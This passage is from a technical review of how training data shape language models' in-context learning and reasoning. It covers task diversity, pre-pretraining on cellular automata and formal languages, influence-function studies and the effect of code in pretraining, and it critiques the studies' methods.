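Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying both the spread of the training tasks and their number, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Some networks solved only their training tasks, some also solved new tasks within the cap, and some solved tasks across the whole sphere. Having enough tasks and having enough spread are therefore separate requirements. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that contain the tasks, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. It also finds that diverse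 training lets a network solve tasks that have zero probability in the training data.

Adding training tasks can even make a network worse at the test tasks if the two differ in the wrong way. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the test error of a simplified transformer on regression. A rough version of their measure of misalignment divides the variance of the test tasks by that of the training tasks in each direction and averages the results. Suppose a task consists of two numbers, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in training. Test tasks with the same variances score 1. If only the second number varies at test time, with a variance of 2, the score is (0/1.8 + 2/0.2)/2 = 5.

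In the simplified model, training on more tasks reduced the error when training and test tasks matched well, but could increase it when they matched badly. A likely reason is that with more tasks, the model learns more exactly which directions matter in training and then gives too little weight to the others. The full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers. Letey and colleagues found that even training on the test distribution is not always best.

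### What could count as a task in a web corpus

Researchers can count tasks when each one is an urn, a Markov chain or a list of eight numbers, but nobody can count the tasks in a web corpus, partly because there is no agreed unit. For Xie and colleagues, a task corresponds to a concept behind a document, such as the conventions of a short biography. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a related proposal that compares in-context learning to topic modelling, in which the model extracts the relevant topic from the examples. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the ideal set of tasks might be all the instructions people want an assistant to follow. They also note that language corpora contain very few texts laid out as examples with answers, so most tasks would have to be implicit in ordinary prose.

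The count also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Translation from French to English could be one task, or it could be separate tasks for recipes, contracts and poems. In the regression experiments, two lists that differ only in the third decimal place count as two tasks, although a network that can solve one can almost solve the other. All the regression tasks were also equally common, whereas a web corpus contains some kinds of text millions of times and others only once. A developer therefore can't use the threshold of 2^14 to 2^15 tasks to work out how many subjects or kinds of document a language model needs. The experiments support the more general expectation that a model is more likely to learn a general procedure if its data contain too many tasks to memorise easily.

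Tasks in real text are also related to one another, so it matters which ones a corpus contains. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on 1 to 16 tasks with whole numbers, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. This tests learning through changes to the weights, not in-context learning, but it shows how much the choice of tasks can matter:

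| Training tasks | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 8, including finding the next number | 72% |
| The same 8 without finding the next number | 17% |
| 16, including finding the next number | 21% |
| The same 16 with twice as much training | 36% |

These are averages of three runs that differed considerably. Every network except the last trained for the same number of steps, so those with 16 tasks had half as much practice on each task as those with eight. Doubling the training for 16 tasks made up for the missing practice, but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Meng and colleagues got most of the transfer from a single closely related task, and the mixture with the most tasks was not the best preparation for the new task.

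## What networks learn from data that have structure but no meaning

Networks trained on urns, Markov chains and lists of random numbers learned procedures that also worked on new tasks of the same kind, even though these data refer to nothing in the world. Other researchers have trained networks on meaningless patterns and then tested them on chess, program code or English. If such training helps, a network can learn from meaningless data part of what it normally learns from text.

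### Automata and brackets

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once by the same rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, the grid is a single row and each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 110 has this list:

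| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its name from the second row, since 01101110 is 110 in binary. Suppose the automaton starts with a single 1 and there are only 0s beyond the ends of the row. Four updates give:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
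| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

In the first update, the fifth cell has the combination 001 and becomes 1. The sixth has 010 and stays 1, and the seventh has 100 and stays 0. Longer runs produce intricate patterns, and Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row.

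A Dyck language consists of all sequences of brackets that close properly. With round and square brackets, ( [ ] ) belongs to the language but ( [ ) ] does not, because the bracket that opened last has to close first. To predict such a sequence, a network must keep track of which brackets are open and in what order, however long ago they opened. English has similar dependencies. In "the keys that the man lost are here", "are" has to agree with "keys" even though a clause separates them. A variant called shuffled Dyck only requires each type of bracket to balance separately, so it includes ( [ ) ].

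### What counts as complex

Researchers often measure the complexity of such data by how much a file compressor can shrink them. Lee and colleagues use the compressor gzip:

complexity = compressed size / original size × 100%

The compressor replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. A row of 1,000 cells that alternates between 0 and 1 therefore shrinks to almost nothing. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, mainly use a related measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the different substrings in a sequence. They also use four classes into which Stephen Wolfram sorted automata by how they develop from a random start:

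- In Class I, all cells end up in the same state.
- In Class II, simple patterns repeat.
- In Class III, the patterns are chaotic and do not repeat.
- In Class IV, complex structures form.

Random noise gets a very high complexity score from gzip because it has few repeats to compress, but it gives a network almost nothing to learn. If a fair coin decides every cell, the best possible prediction is 50% for each state, whatever came before. A new network already starts close to that, so training has hardly any error to reduce. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), training on random numbers changed a network's weights far less than training on music or artificial grammars. It still made the network slightly but consistently better at predicting language afterwards.

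A high score can also come from a pattern that gzip can't detect. Compressors can barely shrink the output of a chaotic automaton, although an eight-bit rule determines each row from the one before. Compressibility therefore can't distinguish unpredictable noise from a regularity that a network might learn.

### One network for each rule

Zhang and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 networks on some of the 256 rules. Each network received 60 successive rows of 100 cells and learned to predict the row one or five steps ahead. The researchers then froze the network's weights and trained only new input and output layers on each test task.

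In the puzzles, the network had to predict the next grid. In an easy puzzle, squares changed colour in a fixed order, while in a hard one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The chess task was to predict the next move in games between strong players. Another test used Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps.

The networks generally reached near-perfect accuracy on the puzzles if the new layers trained for long enough, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly they reached 80%. For Nim they lowered the bar to 20%, which most networks could not exceed. These are the correlations with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the rule:

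| Task | What the researchers measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | Speed of reaching 80% | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzle | Speed of reaching 80% | 0.39 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% | 0.63 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that a straight line accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the results. On average, Classes III and IV gave better results than Classes I and II, and Class IV was best for chess. Predicting one step ahead prepared the networks better than predicting five.

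Networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzle and chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at intermediate complexity, or the "edge of chaos", an older term for the region between order and disorder. They suggest that chaotic data are too random to learn from. This explanation doesn't fit Rule 150 very well, because under that rule a cell simply becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. The data have a perfectly reliable pattern, which the network either failed to find or found without gaining anything useful for chess. The evidence for a peak also depends on a small number of rules, since the overall correlations between complexity and performance are positive.

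Each row of an automaton contains all the information needed to calculate the next one. Even so, networks trained on more complex rules gave more attention to the last ten rows, with a correlation of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these networks learned a more elaborate method than they needed, and that this made them useful for other tasks. They did not test this, for example by preventing a network from attending to earlier rows.

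### Whether exposure to complexity is enough

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Their experiment supports this only if the frozen networks contain something like a general ability to reason, acquired it from complex data, and needed little else.

The frozen-layer test measures how useful a network's fixed processing is to the two layers trained around it, but that processing need not involve any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues mention reservoir computing, in which engineers train only the output weights of a randomly connected network and can still predict chaotic systems. A large random network combines its inputs in so many ways that a trained output layer can often find useful combinations. A frozen network can therefore do well on this test without having learned anything from automata.

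The relevant comparison is with an untrained network, whose results Zhang and colleagues plot as a dashed line in their charts. They do not state how far above this line the trained networks lie, and their significance tests only compare the rules with one another. The correlations could arise partly because training on very simple data harms a network. A network that trains on rows of identical cells may lose some of the variety of its initial random weights, which would make complex rules look good by comparison.

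The networks for complex rules probably also trained longer before the freeze, so complexity was probably not the only thing that varied. Zhang and colleagues stopped runs early when the loss on fresh data no longer improved, and in a separate experiment they found that networks needed more tokens to converge on complex rules.

Much of the learning also happened on the test tasks. The new layers trained for up to 1,000 epochs on the easy puzzle and 10,000 on the hard one, and they learned chess from real games. In the smallest version of GPT-2, every possible move adds 768 trained weights to each of the input and output layers. So exposure to automata was not enough for any of these tasks, and complex automata were hardly necessary for the puzzles, since the networks generally solved them in the end. The results support only the claim that training on complex automata can help a network learn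 some other tasks faster.

### Automata before English

Pre-pretraining is a short stage of training on artificial data before pretraining on language. All the weights can change in the later stage, unlike in the frozen-layer test, so the artificial data only provide a different starting point. Lee and colleagues generated the artificial data with neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network with random weights updates the cells of a grid. The grid has 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and the network calculates a cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours.

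A program cuts each grid into 36 blocks of four cells. Each block is one token, and because a cell can have ten states, there are 10,000 possible tokens. A sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 53 successive grids. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that gzip compressed to more than half their original size. Every sequence has its own rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The 164 million tokens come from at least 80,000 rules.

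The researchers then replaced the input and output layers and trained the model on text. They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely tokens. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion weights:

| Data in the first stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
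|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

The automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. On web text, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.63 per token. The benefit also appeared in models with 400 million, 600 million and 3 billion weights. On a collection of educational web pages, it grew from 4% for the 1.6-billion-weight model to 6% for the 3-billion-weight model, which converged 1.6 times faster than a model without the first stage.

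Web text in the first stage did not help the models predict web text, but it added less than 2% to the nine billion tokens of web text they trained on afterwards. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of text, ten times the amount of automata data, and let this model keep its input layer's representations of the tokens. The model trained on automata still reached a perplexity 5% lower than the one trained on extra educational text, and converged 1.4 times faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text teaches mostly shallow, local patterns, and that text is repetitive, whereas each automaton has a new rule. The comparison shows that automata added something the extra text did not, but not that they could replace text, because every model received the nine billion tokens.

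The gains in reasoning were small. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's training questions, models with the automata stage solved 37.9% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% for models without it. On a single attempt, the scores were 4.4% and 3.8%. Models that started on brackets reached 37.4% in 32 attempts, not significantly different from the automata result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, scores were not significantly better than with ordinary training.

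On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. More varied answers could explain this pattern, since four different guesses are more likely to include the right one than four similar ones.

To find out which parts of the model were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of its weights to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. This fits the data, because predicting a block requires attending to several blocks in the previous grid. The other main component, the MLP layers, processes each token's list of numbers separately. Keeping the MLP weights from the first stage made the model worse at predicting web text and made little difference for code.

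The pre-pretrained models also had 22 times as many attention heads with signs of prefix matching as untrained models. But models trained on ordinary text develop such heads early in training anyway, so it is unclear how much the heads contribute to the lower final loss.

The best complexity depended on the text that came later. Automata that gzip could only shrink to more than 50% of their size helped most with web text, while those that it shrank to 30–40% helped most with code. Web text is also harder to compress than code, since gzip shrinks it to 60–70% of its size and code to 32%. Lee and colleagues say that complex automata also suit mathematics, which is about as hard to compress as web text, but they report the comparison only for web text and code. Matching the complexity of the two stages is therefore a plausible rule, but it is based on only two cases. Adding more automata data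 continued to help when the automata had two cell states, but the benefit levelled off when they had ten or fifteen.

### Brackets, sorting, logic and music

Lee and colleagues took their bracket language from *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), which used formal languages for pre-pretraining. According to *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 study found that such data helped more per token than natural language. But Veitsman and colleagues note that the 2025 study reported only limited gains on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability.

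Jiang and colleagues compared ten kinds of data that simple programs can generate, including brackets, Rule 110, reversing a list and sorting it. They first trained transformers with only two layers on one kind of data, then trained them on a separate test task. Nested brackets raised accuracy at recalling an item from a list from about 10% to 98%. This makes sense, because closing a bracket correctly requires finding its partner earlier in the sequence. When the researchers shuffled the sequences that had helped most with each task, the benefit disappeared. Other data had more mixed effects:

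| First stage | Recall | Addition | Addition with reversed digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates from a list | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| The same, keeping only the attention layers | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Rule 110 | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention layers from removing duplicates, MLP layers from Rule 110 | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

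Training on removing duplicates prepared the attention layers for recall and sorting, but the other layers learned something that interfered. Training on Rule 110 helped with addition but had no effect on recall. The usefulness of a kind of data therefore depends both on its complexity and on whether the skill it requires matches the later task.

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on examples of removing duplicates, merging lists and sorting, before training them on real corpora. After 2.1 million tokens of this artificial data, the models needed only 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code with comments, to reach the same loss as models trained without it. For mathematics problems, they needed 86% as much data after 10.4 million artificial tokens. More artificial data did not always help further.

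Keeping only the MLP layers from the first stage worked better than keeping only the attention layers for ordinary language, while the reverse was true for code without comments. The result for ordinary language conflicts with the one for neural cellular automata, where the MLP layers made predictions of web text worse. The first stages taught different skills, and the table above suggests that these can end up in different layers, so neither result is likely to hold in general.

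In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) argue that brackets and sorting require too narrow a range of skills. They generated formal proofs from 247 patterns of inference, such as deriving Q from "if P then Q" and P. Their program starts from a conclusion and works backwards to premises that would support it. The model has to produce the next step of a proof from the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, brackets or list operations, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

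| First stage | Perplexity | Accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| List operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal proofs | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The 17 tasks test skills such as handling word forms, string operations and reading comprehension. The model that started with proofs reached 80% on them after 36 billion fewer tokens than the model without a first stage. The proofs made little difference on BLiMP, where all four models levelled off near 80%. Cheng and colleagues trained each model only once at full length, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%, which excluded any task that only the model without a first stage could do.

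The perplexities in the table differ by at most 1%, whereas Lee and colleagues found differences of up to 6%. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 400 tokens of text per weight, compared with about 33 for Lee and colleagues' largest model. The differences are likely smaller because a good starting point matters less for predicting text as training on text continues, but the two studies also used different artificial data.

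The results were weaker in a study that used little text. Veitsman and colleagues trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese from BabyLM, a competition for learning from limited data, after first training some of them on piano music, cellular automata, protein sequences or sentences from artificial grammars. Music, the grammars and an automaton with 16 states clearly lowered the later loss on language, and models in the best conditions needed only about 60% of the usual tokens. A noisier automaton with 256 states gave an early advantage that disappeared by 220 million tokens, and proteins were hardly more useful than random numbers. Giving the grammars' words Zipfian frequencies made no difference.

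None of these data reliably improved results on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. The effects were around one percentage point, which the tests may be too coarse to measure. Training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than training first on any of the symbolic data, and it also improved the English and Dutch test results. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they compared automata with extra text. The amount of text in the main stage may explain part of the difference, since extra English should help a model more when it otherwise gets little of it.

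### A language model trained on no language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, left out the training on text altogether. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million weights and trained on 150 billion tokens of artificial data. Its tokens are bytes, groups of eight binary digits, so it can process text in any script. A program generates each training sequence from a new artificial "language":

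1. It creates 8 to 32 nodes, each of which holds a number between −1 and 1 and receives input from two to eight nodes.
2. When a node updates, its new value is clip(σ(f(inputs)) + noise). Here f is a random function from one of six families, such as weighted sums and decision trees, and σ is another simple function, such as a sine. The clip keeps the result between −1 and 1.
3. Most nodes update at every step, but some do so only every 2, 4, 8 or up to 64 steps, which lets earlier events have effects much later.
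4. At each step, the program reads the first eight nodes as binary digits, with 1 for values in the upper half of the range and 0 for the lower half. Together they form one byte.

For example, if the eight values are −0.4, 0.8, −0.1, −0.9, 0.2, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5, the digits are 01001101. In ordinary text this byte stands for a capital M, but here it has no meaning. The model receives only the bytes, so it has to infer from them how the hidden nodes behave.

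This follows the Bayesian account of in-context learning, and the researchers designed the prior over languages. The noise gives every possible sequence of bytes some probability, so even English is not ruled out. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings by how well models trained on its output predicted natural language. Real text therefore influenced the data indirectly, though so few settings could not encode any vocabulary.

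The researchers then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its weights. They measured its loss in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ p(next byte). A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 bytes has a loss of 8. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 19% for the right byte. Part of the range comes from the encoding, since an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese or Hindi character usually takes three.

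The model also predicted source code, molecules, proteins, DNA, piano music and speech better than three standard compression methods. On source code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a compressor that counts what followed the same few bytes earlier in the file. On DNA the model needed 1.94 bits per letter, barely less than the 2 bits needed if all four letters were equally likely.

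Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report that the model also learned to count, compare numbers and add approximately. When it read the numbers from 2 upwards, it could give the next one exactly once they reached three digits, if the step involved no carry. It could manage steps with a carry at four digits, and steps past several nines at five. Given 8,192 pairs of three-digit numbers marked by which was larger, it judged new pairs with 97% accuracy when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. The researchers point out that people also find close numbers harder to compare.

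A simpler explanation is that the model mostly compared first digits. Three-digit numbers always have different first digits if one is half the other. If they differ by a fifteenth, their first digits differ in about 35% of cases, assuming the numbers are spread evenly. A model that compared first digits and guessed when they matched would then be right about 68% of the time (35% + 65%/2). Learning this from examples is still an achievement for a model that has never seen a numeral, but it doesn't require a sense of quantity. In the addition test, the model only had to judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number, not produce the sum. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum came closer to the third number.

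Its result on prime numbers has a similar explanation. The model read a sequence with one symbol for each prime and another for every other number, and after a million numbers its loss was 0.28 bits per symbol. A predictor that used only the frequency of primes around that point would have a loss of 0.37. Also ruling out even numbers would lower this to 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would lower it to 0.25. The model could therefore have reached 0.28 by learning regular gaps, without any general test for primes. On the binary digits of π, which follow a definite rule but show no pattern that it could use, it did no better than guessing.

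### Predicting text and understanding it

*Learning to Learn a Language* measures success on natural text only by how well the model predicts the next byte. A model can predict many bytes correctly from spelling, common words and phrases that recur in Wikipedia articles. PPMd does this by counting, and the Prior-Fitted Language Model needed only about 15% fewer bits than PPMd on source code. The paper also states that the model predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. The model loses everything it learns about English when the context ends, and it was trained on contexts of at most about a million bytes.

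Understanding a text would include the ability to answer questions about it or draw conclusions that it does not state. The experiments with pre-pretraining suggest that lower loss is a poor guide to such abilities. Veitsman and colleagues lowered the loss with music and artificial grammars but found no reliable improvement on their tests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models that started with brackets had the same final perplexity as models that started with proofs, but their scores on the language tasks differed by seven percentage points. Researchers could test the Prior-Fitted Language Model for understanding by following the million bytes of Wikipedia with examples of questions and answers, then asking about facts that the articles imply but do not state.

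## Which parts of human text support reasoning

Reasoning can be defined as reaching an answer through intermediate steps, since drawing a conclusion that a text does not state usually takes more than one step. By this definition, a model reasons when it calculates (7 − 4) × 7 by writing "7 − 4 = 3" and then "3 × 7 = 21", but not when it gives the height of Mount Everest, which it only has to recall.

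Factual recall and reasoning could depend on different documents. A model can learn Everest's height only from text that states it. But a page that works through (9 − 2) × 5 shows the steps for solving (7 − 4) × 7, even though it doesn't contain the answer. If models learn the steps, many documents should each help a little with every problem of that kind, whereas if they store answers, the few documents that contain the specific problem should matter most.

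### The documents behind sums and slopes

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated which parts of human text support reasoning. It used influence functions, which estimate a training document's effect on an output without retraining. The study covered two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time when writing out the steps.

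Ranking the whole training corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. A positive score means the document makes the model's answer, including its steps, more probable. The researchers divided each score by the amount of information in the answer to make scores comparable between long and short answers.

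Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. The same held for three of the four combinations of model and task, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their total influence varied less from question to question. Any large sample seems to contain enough documents that help with slopes, but it may miss a document that is highly influential for a factual question.

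The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found an answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they counted answers whose steps were spread over separate documents. They did find documents that showed how to solve the problems. Among the top 100 documents for the slope questions, 7 different documents calculated a slope in code and 13 gave the equation. At least one such document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

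Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. One result fits this conclusion less well. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. If reasoning drew on a broader set of documents, that share should have been smaller. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the difference could also be noise.

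The sample might also have missed the documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues reply that for 13 of the 20 sums, they found answers to individual steps in the sample but outside the top 500. This is good evidence for arithmetic, because the models had the answers available and apparently made little use of them. For slopes and equations together, however, the same search found answers to only three steps, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is much less informative for these tasks.

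### Whether the influential documents taught the procedure

Influence scores might pick out documents that resemble the task but didn't teach it to the model. The calculation uses the finished model's gradients, and a page about slopes will probably produce gradients similar to those of a question about slopes. But the model may have learned subtraction from price lists and division from recipes, and learned very little from the page about slopes.

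Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The correlations mostly disappeared, so similar wording cannot explain them, although the layout of the steps seemed to explain some. To check the influence scores, they took a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the most influential fine-tuning documents and trained it again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or chose them only by the similarity of their gradients. The gradient comparison is the closest test of whether the influence scores measure only resemblance.

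These checks answer only part of the objection. Removing documents from a small fine-tuning set leaves few substitutes, but a pretraining corpus contains many other examples of subtraction. The control questions cannot distinguish a document that taught a procedure from one that merely uses it. The scores also omit the attention layers, where some of the reasoning may take place. Ruis and colleagues have shown that documents containing procedures are relevant to these answers, but not that the models would fail without them.

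### Social and scientific questions

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) looked for influential regions of a corpus instead of individual documents. It studied OLMo3-7B, whose training data are public. Automatic classifiers sorted web pages and scanned documents into 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums, making 576 bins. The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, and averaged their influence on four multiple-choice tests.

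SocialIQA contains questions about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions that are supposed to require reasoning. The other two tests come from MMLU and cover knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM. The models chose from fixed answers without writing out steps, so "reasoning" has a looser meaning here than in the work on sums and slopes.

Customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums supported SocialIQA most, along with text about literature and social life. Documentation, academic writing and technical subjects supported the other three tests, so ARC-Challenge had a profile much like those of the two knowledge tests. The social and scientific reasoning tests differed more in which topics supported them than the social and scientific knowledge tests did. The largest difference between the reasoning tests was 0.91 standard deviations, for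 literature, compared with 0.63 between the knowledge tests.

The most influential bin for SocialIQA was an odd one, customer support pages about literature. Its documents average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue and many uses of "I" and "you". *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later account of the same study, gives this bin's influence in standard deviations from the average bin. The last column shows the results of a test in which the model had to forget influential documents:

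| Test | Influence of literature × customer support | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting influential documents |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | 1.60 points |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.3 | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU STEM | −5.8 | 0.20 points |

At 16 standard deviations, this one bin accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's influence across all 576 bins (16²/576). It also lowers the correlations between SocialIQA's profile and the other three, which are 0.06 to 0.22 with the bin and about 0.35 to 0.37 without it. Even without the bin, they are far below the 0.76 to 0.86 among the other three. SocialIQA therefore does differ from the rest in these data, but anyone who wants to improve a model's social reasoning should first find out what is in that bin.

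For the forgetting test, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to predict selected documents worse while trying to preserve its other abilities. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a site with the study's data, they made the model forget either the 200 most influential documents in a topic or 1,000 random documents from it. They repeated this for all 24 topics with three seeds each. Forgetting the influential documents hurt performance on SocialIQA clearly more than forgetting the random ones. The effect was weak for MMLU STEM and not significant for MMLU Social Sciences, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting the random documents hurt performance slightly more.

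Unlearning thus gives some support to the findings about social reasoning but none to those about scientific reasoning. It also tests less than the map of topics and formats covers, because it compares only documents on the same topic. It therefore doesn't show whether forgetting literature would lower SocialIQA scores more than forgetting industrial topics would.

The score may also have dropped because the selected documents resemble the test questions. The researchers chose documents whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of the test questions, and unlearning then pushed the weights the opposite way. This could lower the score even if the model had learned the skill from other text. Retraining without the documents would avoid this problem.

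### Code as a test case

Matlin and colleagues left code out of their bins because the categories only suit web pages. Ruis and colleagues found a lot of code among the documents that influenced reasoning. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared near the top of the rankings ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code appeared twice as often. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less probable. Influence scores therefore can't show whether code helps on balance, but developers can easily test this by training models with and without it.

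Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, did this in experiments from 2024 that involved 64 pretraining runs. Most of the models had 470 million weights, and some had 2.8 billion. For the text-only condition, they removed GitHub and StackExchange from the corpus. They tested reasoning with 11 benchmarks in ordinary language, including question answering and sentence completion, and world knowledge with two sets of trivia-style questions. They first varied the share of code in 200 billion training tokens. These are the changes relative to a model trained on no code, so a change of +10% would take a score of 40 to 44:

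| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | benefit roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Because the total was fixed, every token of code replaced a token of text. The loss of world knowledge is unsurprising, since programs rarely contain the facts needed to answer trivia questions. It is more surprising that a model could reason about as well as before with three quarters of its text replaced by code. Some code clearly helped on the reasoning benchmarks, but code alone was not sufficient, since training only on code gave poor results.

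The benefit could come from several features of code. Programs follow a strict syntax and carry out procedures one step at a time, and many also contain comments that explain the steps in English. Aryabumi and colleagues compared kinds of code by training models on code alone and replacing part of it with something else:

| Replacement | Share replaced | Reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
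| Markup, such as HTML | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| GitHub issues, StackExchange and notebooks | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Artificial Python problems with verified solutions | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The Python problems helped most despite having the smallest share. When the researchers used them in the first stage of training and then continued on text, the gain in reasoning shrank to about 2%. Markup has nested syntax and carries out no procedure, but its benefit may come from the ordinary prose in web pages rather than from syntax. StackExchange threads also contain prose, and adding any English to a model that otherwise trains only on code could improve its results on English benchmarks. These comparisons show that the quality and kind of code matter, but they don't isolate the effects of syntax, comments or execution.

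Later work has proposed more specific explanations. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) suggests that code helps because it builds larger structures out of smaller ones of the same kind, as bracket languages do. But it finds, as Jiang and colleagues did, that different artificial data help with different skills, which makes it less likely that "structure" has a single benefit. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) considers a narrower skill, writing requests to outside software in the required format. It proposes that code familiarizes models with the necessary braces, colons and quotation marks, and teaches them that brackets must balance. This plausibly explains how models learn the format, but a correctly formatted request can still make no sense.

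Obfuscation can separate some of these features. It replaces the meaningful names in a program, so that a variable called "slope" might become "v1", without changing what the program does. *ObscuraCoder* uses obfuscated code to help programming models rely less on surface syntax and learn from less data. A similar experiment could test whether training on code still improves reasoning in ordinary language when the names and comments carry no information. If it did, the benefit would have to come from the structure of the programs or the procedures they carry out.

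### Early or late in training

Aryabumi and colleagues also varied when models encountered code. One model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text and 10% code, so about 55% of its training data were code. Another trained on an even mixture of code and text throughout. The first beat a text-only model on reasoning by 8.8% and the second by only 3.2%, although the two trained on nearly the same amount of code.

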